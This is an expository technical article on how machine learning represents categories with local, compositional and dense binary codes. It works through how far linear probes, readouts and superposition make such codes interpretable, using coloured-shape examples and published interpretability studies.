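# Binary and distributed codes for categories in machine learning, and how readable they are

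## Three ways to represent many categories with few units

Machine learning systems represent categories, such as words, blood types or kinds of vehicle, as patterns of numbers. A *unit* is one coordinate of the representation, such as a column of an input table or an artificial neuron in a trained network. Its *activation* is the number it holds for a particular input. The simplest units have two states, on (1) and off (0). A *code* is the rule that gives each item its pattern of activations.

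Codes for the same items can differ greatly in length, and the short ones are often hard to read because nobody can tell what a single unit stands for. The compression itself may be the cause, but a code can also be hard to read because its patterns are unrelated to the items' properties, or because it has to represent several items at once.

Pairing four colours (red, green, blue and black) with four shapes (circle, square, triangle and star) gives sixteen coloured shapes. In 1989, the vision researcher Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to compare the ways brain cells might represent things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, and Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) later applied the example to artificial neural networks.

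A *local code* gives each item its own unit, so the sixteen items take sixteen units. (Programmers call this format *one-hot* when they use it as input to a model.) A *compositional code* describes items by properties that vary independently, here colour and shape. It uses four units for the colours and four for the shapes, eight in all, and two of them are on for any item. A *dense code* uses only four units, which have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns, and assigns the patterns to items arbitrarily.

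| Item | Local code (16 units) | Compositional code (4 colour, 4 shape units) | Dense code (4 units) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red circle | 1000 0000 0000 0000 | 1000 1000 | 0110 |
| red square | 0100 0000 0000 0000 | 1000 0100 | 1001 |
| green circle | 0000 1000 0000 0000 | 0100 1000 | 0011 |
| black star | 0000 0000 0000 0001 | 0001 0001 | 1110 |

In the dense column, the red circle and the red square differ on every unit, while the red circle and the black star differ on only one. The shapes' colours and forms don't explain these differences.

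Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) gave the classic definitions in *Distributed Representations*. A local representation uses one computing element per entity, while a distributed one spreads each entity over many elements, each of which helps represent many entities. By that definition, the compositional and dense codes are both distributed. In both, a unit stands for a set of items, and the whole pattern identifies one item. But the compositional code's "red" unit covers the four red shapes, whereas the second unit of the dense code covers eight items that have nothing in common except that unit.

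Hinton and colleagues also say that a set of items should have its own unit when membership in the set implies something about membership in other sets, because a connection strength can then capture the implication. If red things happen to be hot in some task, one connection from the red unit captures this for all four red items, including any that the network has not yet seen. No single connection in the dense code can do this.

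### How many items fit

With *n* on/off units, a local code can represent *n* items. If every pattern can stand for an item, the same units can represent 2^*n* items. Representing *N* items therefore takes at least ⌈log₂ *N*⌉ units (the base-2 logarithm of *N*, rounded up to a whole number). Sixteen items need four units, seventeen need five, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words needs sixteen.

Between these extremes are codes with exactly *k* units on, which hold

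C(*n*, *k*) = *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)

items. Setting *k* = 1 gives back the local code. Eight units with two on have 28 patterns. The compositional code for coloured shapes uses 16 of these, and the other 12 would be two colours or two shapes together, which no single item has. When *n* is large, even a small *k* goes a long way: 100 units with three on have 161,700 patterns. A code in which only a few of many available units are on for any one input is a *sparse code*.

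A compositional code with one unit on in each group can represent as many items as the product of the group sizes. If the shapes also came in four sizes, twelve units would cover 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 items. A local code would need 64 units, and a dense code would need six.

The codes differ in length because their units convey different amounts of information. Hinton and colleagues point out that a binary unit which is on with probability *p* conveys −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) of information, which peaks at one bit when the unit is on half the time. If the sixteen items are equally frequent, a unit of the local code is on one time in sixteen and conveys about 0.34 bits, a colour unit is on one time in four and conveys 0.81, and a unit of the dense code conveys the full bit. Every pattern in the dense code therefore represents an item, so a single wrong unit turns one item into another.

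Recordings from the brain show something like this exponential growth. Rolls, Treves and Tovee measured how much information neurons in the visual cortex carry about which stimulus an animal is seeing. The information rose roughly linearly, from 0.33 bits with one neuron to 2.77 bits with fourteen. Each extra bit doubles the number of stimuli the neurons can tell apart, so that number grew about exponentially with the number of neurons, whereas in a local code it would have grown proportionally. Still, 2.77 bits is only enough to separate about seven equally likely stimuli, while fourteen on/off units could form 16,384 patterns.

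### One spectrum or two strategies

In 1989 Thorpe compared four codes, which he named local, semi-local, semi-distributed and high-distributed. The semi-local code is the compositional one, with separate units for colours and shapes, and the high-distributed code is the dense one. The semi-distributed code also describes items by colour and shape, but it uses several units for each colour and several others for each shape. For example, units A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. In this order the codes look like a single spectrum, from the local code, which turns on one unit per item and needs the most units, to the high-distributed code, which sometimes turns on four and needs the fewest.

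Olah argues that this line mixes two strategies. Moving from the local to the compositional code changes the features (the properties or items that a representation encodes) from pairs such as "red circle" to "red" and "circle", each still with its own unit. Olah calls this *composition*. The dense code uses the pairs as features again, but represents sixteen of them with four units. This is *superposition*, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already made the same distinction under slightly different names, calling the first strategy "decomposability".

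Both strategies use the same set of patterns. Olah argues that *m* binary units offer a number of patterns that is exponential in *m*, and that a code can use them in one of two ways. If the features are yes/no properties that combine freely, *n* features have 2^*n* combinations, each of which needs its own pattern, so *m* units can hold only *m* features. For example, four units could encode "red or not", "round or not", "large or not" and "striped or not", which would use all sixteen patterns. If the features never combine, each needs only one pattern, so four units can hold sixteen features. But then no pattern is left to represent two features at once, and recovering a feature takes more than a weighted sum of the units.

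Many real cases fall in between. Suppose a screen can show none, one or two of the sixteen coloured shapes, with no repeats. That makes 1 + 16 + 120 = 137 possible displays, so a binary code needs at least eight units. If any subset of the sixteen can appear, there are 65,536 displays and the minimum is sixteen units, the same as the local code. These minimums only count patterns, and a simple mechanism might not be able to read the eight-unit code. So the more items can appear together, the fewer units a compact code can save. Olah describes the in-between cases as composition with holes in it: when most combinations are rare or never occur, their patterns can represent other features. Thorpe's semi-distributed code is a small example, and trained networks appear to use the same gaps on a much larger scale.

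The word "distributed" hides all of this. It also covers a case that involves neither strategy. Take four items and four units that can be negative as well as positive:

| Item | Pattern |
| --- | --- |
| A | +1 +1 +1 +1 |
| B | +1 −1 +1 −1 |
| C | +1 +1 −1 −1 |
| D | +1 −1 −1 +1 |

Every unit is active for every item, and no single unit identifies an item. The first unit has the same value for all four. The items are still easy to recover. A test for B multiplies the four activations by +1, −1, +1, −1 and adds the results, which gives 4 for B and 0 for A, C and D. This kind of test, a weighted sum of units compared with a threshold, is called a *linear readout*. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that a linear readout works as well as it would on a local code whenever the features' directions are at right angles to one another, so a code can be as distributed as possible and contain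 no superposition. Olah sets such codes aside as merely rotated versions of ordinary ones.

Whether a code is local or distributed also depends on what counts as an item. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define a distributed representation as a many-to-many relation between two kinds of thing, such as concepts and neurons. By that definition, the compositional code is distributed with respect to coloured shapes and local with respect to colours. Counting the active units does not settle the question either. Masquelier and Kheradpisheh (2018), in *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns*, note that a local code may keep several copies of each unit and remain local. They classify codes by how many different stimuli one neuron responds to. *Local versus distributed* (2005), a commentary from a long dispute over these terms in psychology, concludes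 that the two terms describe coding strategies poorly. That seems right for readability, because someone told only that a code is distributed does not know whether its units have names, whether some weighted sums of its units do, or whether only the complete pattern means anything.

### What "interpretable" can mean

"Readable" is itself ambiguous, and much disagreement about compact codes comes from mixing up three properties.

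The weakest is that the information can be decoded. All three codes for the coloured shapes have this property, since a table with sixteen rows translates any of them back into items. Researchers who study trained networks have no such table, so they train a linear readout, called a *linear probe*, to detect a chosen feature. They collect activations for many inputs, label each input (red or not red, for example), fit the probe's weights to the labels, and test it on new inputs. A linear probe is a stricter test than a lookup table, and on a dense code its success depends on which group of items it has to pick out.

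A probe's success does not establish that a code has a feature for the property being probed. Olah gives the example of probing the local code for "red". The probe puts a positive weight on each of the four units for red shapes and is always right. But the code does not seem to have a "red" feature. It has a red-circle unit, a red-square unit and so on, and the grouping comes from the researcher's labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, warns that in real data a probe can also rely on something that merely correlates with the property. For example, a probe for parts of speech may be detecting word frequency. The review adds that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise, even when the representation contains no information about the property.

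A stronger property is that single units, or fixed combinations of them, have a meaning we can state. Such a combination is a *direction* in the space of activations, like A plus B for green. Both the local code, which needs sixteen names, and the compositional code, which needs eight, have this property. The best description of a unit in the dense code is a list of eight unrelated items. The property matters more as the number of items grows, because each new property in a compositional code adds to the list of names but multiplies the number of possible items. Hinton and colleagues saw why named units appeal to theorists, but cautioned that the sense of understanding they give can be illusory if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences. Trained networks can mix these kinds of code. Masquelier and Kheradpisheh observe that an image classifier has a local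 code in its last layer by design, with one unit per category, and that in its hidden layers some units respond to a single category and others to several.

The third property, which belongs to the model rather than the code, is whether the model uses the information someone has decoded. A unit that represents only red would be easy to read, but it would have no effect on the model's output if all its outgoing connections were zero.

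Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found such mismatches in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and keeps a set of activations for each. They trained it to count up to ten black shapes, which it did without error. They then compared linear probes with *activation patching*, which copies activations from a run on one image into the same place in a run on another and checks whether the answer changes. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from an object's patch with more than 90 percent accuracy, but patching there did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count from object patches only roughly, but copying one patch from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though both images contained the object in that patch. These results come from one small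 model tested on artificial images. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers no longer use the object patches, but they call this explanation preliminary.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report a similar gap in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They took an existing probe for whether a statement is true and decomposed the model's activations with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a network trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the directions by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. Only 12 directions appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

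Removing 16 entries that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 percent of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing 16 random entries flipped 1 percent. The design accounts for part of the gap between 13 and 6 percent, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared entries for their influence on the answer. But it does not explain why removing the probe-only entries affected the answer so little, even though it shifted the probe's reading much further than removing the shared entries did.

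## What a linear readout can select from a dense code

An artificial neuron responds according to the size of a weighted sum of its inputs. One neuron in the next layer can therefore detect anything that a linear readout can select from a code. If "red" is selectable, later parts of a network can respond to red things directly, but otherwise they need extra neurons to compute it first. We assume for now that the code represents one item at a time.

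### Selecting a single item

A linear readout can select any single item in a dense code, whatever its pattern. If each unit is +1 when on and −1 when off, the readout can use the item's own pattern as its weights. Each unit then adds 1 to the score if it matches the pattern and subtracts 1 if it differs. With *d* units, the item itself scores *d*, and an item that differs from it on *h* units scores *d* − 2*h*. Any other item differs on at least one unit and scores at most *d* − 2, so a threshold of *d* − 1 separates the selected item from all the others.

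In the dense code for the sixteen coloured shapes, the red circle has the pattern 0110, which gives the weights −1, +1, +1, −1. The red circle scores 4, the black star (1110) scores 2, the green circle (0011) scores 0 and the red square (1001) scores −4. A threshold of 3 picks out the red circle.

The readout becomes more sensitive to noise as the code gets longer. An item's own score is *d*, and the nearest other item always scores 2 less, so the relative margin is 2/*d*. That is half the score with four units, but only an eighth with the sixteen units needed for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. If every activation has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the score has an error with standard deviation σ√*d*, while the threshold stays only 1 below the item's score. With σ = 0.25 and normally distributed errors, the readout misses its item about 2 percent of the time with four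 units and 16 percent with sixteen. A local code avoids this problem because its readout uses one unit, however many items there are. A designer can also widen the gap by adding units so that any two patterns differ in several places.

### Selecting a group

To select "red", a readout needs one set of weights and one threshold that put all four red items above the threshold and the other twelve below it. A group that can be selected this way is *linearly separable* from the rest.

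A linear readout cannot select "red" from the dense code above. The red circle (0110) and the red square (1001) are exact opposites, so each weight adds to one score what it subtracts from the other, and the two scores sum to zero for any choice of weights. The sixteen patterns form eight opposite pairs, and the scores in each pair sum to zero in the same way. The other two red items can belong to at most two of these pairs, so at least five pairs contain no red item. The threshold would have to be below zero for the scores of the red circle and red square to both exceed it, but above zero for both scores of a pair without red items to stay below it.

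This failure is typical. Sixteen patterns form 2^16 = 65,536 possible groups, counting the empty group and the full set. According to OEIS's *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, only 1,882 of them are linearly separable, or about 3 percent. The share drops quickly as units are added: 14 of 16 groups with two units, 104 of 256 with three, and about one in 45,000 with five. It also depends on the size of the group:

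| Items in the group | Possible groups | Linearly separable | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 2 | 120 | 32 | 27% |
| 3 | 560 | 96 | 17% |
| 4 | 1,820 | 88 | 4.8% |
| 8 | 12,870 | 104 | 0.8% |

The patterns are the corners of a four-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ on one unit. The separable pairs are the 32 edges. Of the 88 separable groups of four, 24 are square faces, where two units are constant and the other two vary. The other 64 each consist of a corner and three of its four neighbours, such as 1111 with 0111, 1011 and 1101. If each unit is 0 or 1 and the weights are 1, 1, 1 and 2, the weighted sums for these four patterns are 5, 4, 4 and 4, and no other pattern has a sum above 3.

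If a designer assigns the patterns at random, the chance that "red" lands on one of the 88 groups is just under 5 percent. Each of the other colours and shapes has the same chance, so a random assignment makes 0.4 of the eight properties selectable on average. At least six in ten assignments make none selectable. Olah also says, in general terms, that a linear probe cannot select most colours or shapes from a dense code.

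### Cover's counting formula

Allowing the units to take any value, instead of just on and off, helps less than one might expect. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counts the groups that a linear readout can select from *N* patterns using *w* adjustable numbers (the weights, plus the threshold if it can vary):

L(*N*, *w*) = 2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *w* − 1)]

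C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The formula assumes that the patterns are in *general position*, which for four units and a threshold means that no five patterns lie on the same flat boundary.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves it by adding one pattern at a time. If a boundary that splits the existing patterns in a given way can pass through the new pattern, shifting it slightly can put the new pattern on either side, so that split becomes two. Otherwise it remains one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point leaves one fewer adjustable number, so L(*N* + 1, *w*) = L(*N*, *w*) + L(*N*, *w* − 1), and repeating this step gives the sum. The theorem is usually named after Cover, but Cover credits several earlier authors and traces their proof to Schläfli.

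For sixteen patterns, four weights and a threshold, the formula gives 3,882 selectable groups. The best choice of values for the four units therefore only about doubles the on/off figure, to 6 percent of all groups. The on/off patterns do worse because many of them lie on the same hyperplane. For example, the eight patterns with their first unit on all lie on one.

Cover also finds that a linear readout has a natural capacity of two patterns per adjustable number. With *w* adjustable numbers and *N* = 2*w* patterns in general position, exactly half of all groups are selectable. When *w* is large, nearly all groups are selectable if *N* is well below 2*w*, and almost none are if it is well above. Four units and a threshold have a capacity of ten patterns, and sixteen units and a threshold have a capacity of 34, while a dense code on sixteen units can hold 65,536 items. A linear readout therefore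 cannot select most groups in a large dense code. This need not matter, because people usually want only certain groups, such as red things or nouns, and a designer can choose the patterns with those groups in mind.

### The same four units, assigned by property

Suppose the first two units encode colour (red 00, green 01, blue 10, black 11) and the last two encode shape (circle 00, square 01, triangle 10, star 11). A red square is then 0001 and a black circle is 1100. The code still has four units and uses all sixteen patterns.

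The items of each colour now form a square face of the cube, because their first two units are the same and only the other two vary. With on and off written as +1 and −1 again, the weights −1, −1, 0, 0 give every red item a score of 2, every green or blue item 0 and every black item −2, so a threshold of 1 selects red. Similar weights select each of the other colours and shapes. A linear readout can therefore select all eight properties, compared with an average of 0.4 under random assignment. Both codes use the same number of units, so the difference comes from how the patterns are assigned.

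In the structured code, a single unit can pick out only four of the six pairs of colours: red or green, blue or black, red or blue, and green or black. It cannot pick out the other two pairs, red with black and green with blue. For any weights, the scores of a red circle and a black circle have the same sum as those of a green circle and a blue circle, so no threshold can separate the first pair from the second. This is the *exclusive-or* problem, because green and blue are the colours with exactly one of the two colour units on. A designer who needs "red or black" can swap some of the colour patterns, but then two other pairs become unselectable.

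A linear readout of the eight-unit compositional code can select any set of colours, but it also cannot select some groups that mix colour and shape. Olah gives the example of a neuron that responds to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles, which is possible only with the local code.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the choice of feature can decide whether a representation looks linear. It cites Nanda and colleagues (2023), who probed a GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes told black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but probes for "my disc" versus "your disc" reached 99 percent in the fourth layer.

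The exclusive-or problem is a plausible explanation. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. If the network has one direction for "mine" and another for "black to move", no weighted sum of the two gives the disc's colour.

### What a probe's success establishes

These counts also help in judging linear probes. In the local code, a probe can pick out any of the 65,536 groups, even arbitrary ones, so its success on "red" is no evidence of how the code is organized.

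Nonlinear probes are even less informative. A linear readout can select any single item from a dense code, so a probe with one hidden layer can use one hidden neuron to detect each of the four red items and respond when any of those neurons is active. The probe itself supplies the grouping, so this works for any group in any code that gives every item a different pattern.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this effect. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. They also trained probes on a *control task*, which assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and keeps that tag in every sentence. A probe can only learn this task by memorizing which word has which tag. They defined *selectivity* as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on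 the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6 percent and left the real score almost unchanged.

The linear probe's 71.2 percent accuracy on random tags is consistent with Cover's result. With 4,096 units, a typical width for a language model, the capacity is about 8,200 patterns, so a linear probe can usually fit arbitrary labels on a few thousand training examples. Testing on new inputs reveals this memorization only if the memorized labels don't carry over to them. In the control task they do carry over, because the same words appear again.

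Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the model, and it scored 74.5 percent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By this gap, called selectivity, it ranked worst among the probes compared, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper attributes this to the assumption that a representation cannot contain the information needed for random labels. That assumption looks wrong for any code that identifies words, since the word determines its random label.

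Researchers now also design control tasks to test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched. Early positions work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, so position predicts the labels as well as before but nothing else does. All 50 probes at the layers of interest beat this control, which shows that they were using information besides position. The average margin was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

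A control task tests the probe, but Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a probe can succeed even if the network has not learned the property. They show mathematically that a linear probe can read almost any smoothly varying property of the input from a wide enough network with random weights. In a simulation with two hidden variables, about 100 random units were enough for near-perfect decoding.

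Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, a pretrained image model, on drawn scenes of four people and two animals. Linear probes explained 88 percent of the variation in the figures' positions. A tuned probe on an untrained copy with random weights still explained 66 percent. The relative difference was much larger when they predicted the activations from the positions, which explained 18 percent of the variation in the trained model's activations and 2 percent in the untrained one's. So training had organized the representation partly around position, but position didn't account for most of it.

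They recommend reporting this reverse score as a share of its maximum, and also reporting whether a probe still works when the image style changes. Both additions are useful, though the reverse score can miss important features that account for little of the variation. As a share of its maximum, it also doesn't distinguish the two codes for the coloured shapes. Whether an item is red explains 1/15 of the variation in the local code and 1/6 in the compositional code. Each is the most that any single yes/no property could explain in that code, so both codes get a perfect score even though only the compositional code has a red unit.

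None of these measurements shows that a network uses the information a probe finds. The chain-of-thought probes come closer because their labels record the results of patching interventions, but the evidence of use comes from the patching itself.

A linear probe's failure is also weak evidence that a code lacks a concept. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a concept being linearly encoded and being linearly recoverable. In the dense code, for example, the four activations are a weighted sum of the local code's sixteen units, each contributing its item's pattern. A linear readout can select "red" from the local code, but usually not after compression into four units with arbitrary patterns, even though those four units still identify every item exactly.

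## What is lost when several items are present at once

All the readouts above dealt with one item at a time. Suppose two different items are present and their patterns add unit by unit, so a unit that is on for both has an activation of 2. Sixteen items form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs, and someone who sees only the sum has to work out which pair produced it.

The local code identifies all 120, because the two active units name the two items.

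In the compositional code, a red circle and a blue square turn on the units for red, blue, circle and square. A red square and a blue circle turn on the same four. Pairs that share a colour are unambiguous, because both shapes must belong to the one colour present. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and another 24 share a shape, so the code identifies 48 pairs. The other 72 differ in both properties, and each turns on the same units as the pair with the shapes swapped.

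In the dense code, a 0 or a 2 in the sum gives that unit's state in both items, but a 1 does not show which item has the unit on. If the items differ on *h* units, there are 2^*h* ways to assign the ones to the two items. This counts each pair twice, so 2^(*h* − 1) pairs have the same sum. The sum therefore identifies a pair only when *h* = 1, which is true of the 32 pairs joined by an edge of the cube. The eight pairs that differ on all four units all add up to 1111. The red circle (0110) and the red square (1001) are one of these pairs, and their sum does not rule out any of the sixteen items.

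| Code | Units | Different sums | Pairs identified | Best guess correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local | 16 | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| Compositional | 8 | 84 | 48 | 70% |
| Dense | 4 | 65 | 32 | 54% |

The last column assumes that all pairs are equally likely and that the observer picks one of the pairs that fit the sum. If units can only be on or off, a unit shared by two items looks the same as a unit used by one. The local and compositional codes still identify as many pairs as before, but the number identified by the dense code drops from 32 to 4.

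Assigning the four-unit patterns by property made every colour and shape selectable when one item was present, but it does not help when several are. The count of 32 is the same for any assignment, because it depends only on the code using all sixteen patterns. The property-based version does not even preserve which colours are present, because red (00) and black (11) have the same sum as green (01) and blue (10). The eight-unit compositional code preserves the list of colours and shapes and loses only the pairing.

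Eight units are enough to give all 120 pairs different sums. One construction, from the theory of error-correcting codes, treats the sixteen four-unit patterns as the elements of a finite field (a number system with sixteen members). Each item's first four units hold its own element, and the last four hold that element's cube. But the last four units would then have no simple meaning, and a designer with only eight units can't both name every unit and give every pair a different sum.

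### The superposition catastrophe

Researchers call this ambiguity the *superposition catastrophe* and usually cite a 1986 paper by von der Malsburg for it. Rosenblatt had already given an example in 1961, which Martin (2021) recounts in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*. A network has one unit each for triangles, squares, the upper half of the visual field and the lower half. It can represent either shape alone in either half, but when all four units are on, their activity doesn't show whether the triangle is above or below the square. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a red apple and a green pear, which a code for colours and shapes can't distinguish from a green apple and a red pear.

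In the superposition catastrophe, "superposition" means adding the patterns of items that are present together. In work on interpretability, including *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), it means storing more features than there are dimensions. Each can occur without the other. The compositional code has eight features on eight units, so it has no superposition in the second sense, yet it confuses 72 of the 120 pairs. The dense code stores sixteen features on four units but loses nothing as long as only one item is present.

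One way to avoid the superposition catastrophe is to handle one object at a time. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) notes that many vision systems use one network to find the objects and a second to read each object's attributes, which increases the number of weights. Another proposal is that brain cells representing the same object fire in synchrony, while those representing different objects fire at different phases of a cycle.

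A third approach changes the code by adding an operation called *binding*. According to *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021), problems like the catastrophe led researchers to add it to distributed codes. With long patterns of +1 and −1, binding can be unit-by-unit multiplication. To represent a red circle and a blue square together, a system can give red, blue, circle and square a random pattern each, multiply red by circle and blue by square, and add the two results. Multiplying the sum by the pattern for red then gives the shape of the red object, plus noise. Red times red is 1 on every unit, so the first part becomes the pattern for circle, while the second part becomes an unrelated pattern that acts as noise. If the shapes had been swapped, the same steps would have produced the pattern for square.

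Binding makes the code harder to read. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* points out that a sum remains similar to its parts, whereas a bound pattern resembles neither of its parts. The pattern for red therefore no longer works as a readout for red things. To find them, someone has to know the binding operation or combine the readouts for all the red items.

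### How much overlap random patterns allow

The dense code represents two items at once poorly, partly because it uses every available pattern, so each item's pattern differs from some others by a single unit. A code with spare units can leave most patterns unused.

Suppose *d* units represent each item by its number in binary, with −1 in place of 0. The *dot product* of two patterns, which measures their overlap, is found by multiplying their activations unit by unit and adding the results. Dividing every activation by √*d* makes a pattern's dot product with itself exactly 1. For two patterns picked at random, the dot product is a sum of *d* terms, each +1/*d* or −1/*d* with equal probability. Its mean is zero and its variance is *d* × 1/*d*² = 1/*d*, so its standard deviation is 1/√*d*.

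With *d* = 1,000, the typical overlap is about 0.03. Neighbouring patterns among the 2^1000 possible ones still have a dot product of 0.998, but a designer who needs only a million items can pick their patterns at random and almost certainly avoid such neighbours. The largest overlap among the 500 billion pairs of items is likely to be around 0.22.

If *k* items are present and their patterns add, we can test for one item by taking the dot product of its pattern with the sum. If the item is present, its own pattern contributes 1. The other patterns contribute random overlaps whose variances add, so the test has noise with a standard deviation of about √(*k*/*d*). This noise is a form of *interference*, the error that other active features cause when their directions overlap with the one being read.

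With 1,000 units, a million items and a threshold of 0.5, normally distributed noise gives these results:

| Items present | Noise (standard deviation) | Expected false detections | Expected misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.3 | almost none |
| 20 | 0.14 | 200 | almost none |
| 50 | 0.22 | 13,000 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 57,000 | 6 |

With ten items present, the threshold is five standard deviations above zero, so an absent item crosses it about three times in ten million. With a hundred present, the threshold is only 1.6 standard deviations above zero, and the 94 or so correct detections are mixed with 57,000 false ones. Raising the threshold to 1 still leaves about 780 false detections and misses half of the items present.

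The expected number of false detections is at most *n* × exp(−*d*/8*k*), where *n* is the number of items in the code, *d* is the number of units, and *k* is the number of items present at once. Keeping this below one takes about 8*k* ln *n* units, which is 1,100 for ten items out of a million. For a code like this, the number of units needed grows in proportion to *k* but only with the logarithm of *n*, so a hundred items at once would take ten times as many units, while going from a million possible items to a trillion would only double the number.

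Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Their readout shifts the same dot products by a threshold and sets negative results to zero, as a layer of artificial neurons would. If the items present are selected at random and the patterns overlap little, the readout identifies exactly which items are present with high probability, for up to the order of *d*/log *n* items.

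The guarantee is much weaker if someone chooses the items to cause errors. For patterns with random entries, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the readout works for every possible set only up to the order of √(*d*/log *n*) items. In the example with a million items, each pattern has a few others that overlap with it by about 0.14. If four of those are present, the item's score exceeds 0.5 even though the item itself is absent. Things that occur together in real data are rarely a random selection, so the table is optimistic for any code that gives related items similar patterns.

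These results also limit the argument in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks* (Garagnani, 2024) that the sum of two overlapping patterns is ambiguous because infinitely many pairs of vectors add up to it. An observer who knows the code only has to consider pairs of patterns that the code uses, and in a long random code normally just one pair fits.

### What compressed sensing adds

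The threshold test looks at each item separately. A more powerful decoder searches for a small set of items whose patterns, added together, reproduce the whole sum. *Compressed sensing* is the branch of mathematics that studies when this works. Its standard result is that the number of dimensions has to grow roughly as

*k* log(*n*/*k*)

for *k* active items out of *n*. The constant in front depends on the decoder and on how much error it has to tolerate. Naming a set of *k* items out of *n* takes roughly *k* log₂(*n*/*k*) bits when *k* is much smaller than *n*, so the rule grows in the same way as the information to be stored. For ten items out of a million, the exact number is 178 bits.

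For random selections, this growth is about the same as for the threshold test. But with a suitable random code, the search can recover every set of *k* items, including sets on which the threshold test fails. The sum can therefore contain the full answer even when no single weighted sum reliably extracts it.

The rule holds only if few items are active, their patterns overlap little, and the activations are close to an exact sum. The decoder must also know every pattern in advance. A designer knows the patterns, but a researcher studying a trained network has to estimate them. The search usually takes many steps, while a threshold test takes one layer of neurons, so a later layer of the same network may be unable to use information that an analyst could recover.

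Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a small example to show why only a few items may be active at once. They represent red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red has the same representation as a light salmon, which is full red plus two-thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three colours may be active, each point in the plane represents only one colour, but the code can no longer represent salmon or white.

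### Do networks learn separate units to avoid the catastrophe?

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argued that the catastrophe pushes networks, and perhaps brains, towards local codes. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), they trained recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry their hidden activations from each step to the next. The items were three-letter words with ten possible first consonants, ten vowels and ten final consonants. After the last word, the network had to turn on the output units for every word in the list, in any order, so its 200 hidden units had to hold the whole list at once.

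They trained separate networks on lists of one, three, five or seven words, drawn from a vocabulary of 30 or 300. Then they showed the networks single words and measured each hidden unit's selectivity. For a letter, selectivity is the gap between the unit's weakest response to any word with the letter and its strongest response to any word without it. A perfect detector scores 1. They counted a unit as a local code if the gap was more than 0.5, and included units that switched off for their letter.

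Martin reports that networks trained on single words from a 300-word vocabulary had no letter units. Those trained on lists of three words had six on average, and those trained on lists of five or seven had 28. Networks trained with a 30-word vocabulary developed units for whole words instead, which covered 21 of the 30 words in the hardest condition. The pattern fits the theory, but the networks trained on lists of seven words from the larger vocabulary got only about 20 percent of their lists right.

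A follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015), tested whether local codes help with new words. The networks now had to recall lists of up to nine words in order, producing each word by turning on the output units for its three letters together. After training on lists from 300 words, a network had 14 selective units (above 0.5), each for a different letter, and recalled new words almost as well as familiar ones. After training on lists from 30 words, it had no selective units and recalled almost no new words. The small vocabulary was only part of the reason, since a network trained on the same 30 words one at a time got 81 percent of new words right.

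None of the networks trained on single words had a unit with selectivity above 0.5. Bowers and colleagues also made the single-word task harder by shrinking the hidden layer from 200 units to as few as 10. Training then took up to ten million trials but still produced no selective units. In these experiments, units became selective, and therefore readable, only when the network had to hold several words at once.

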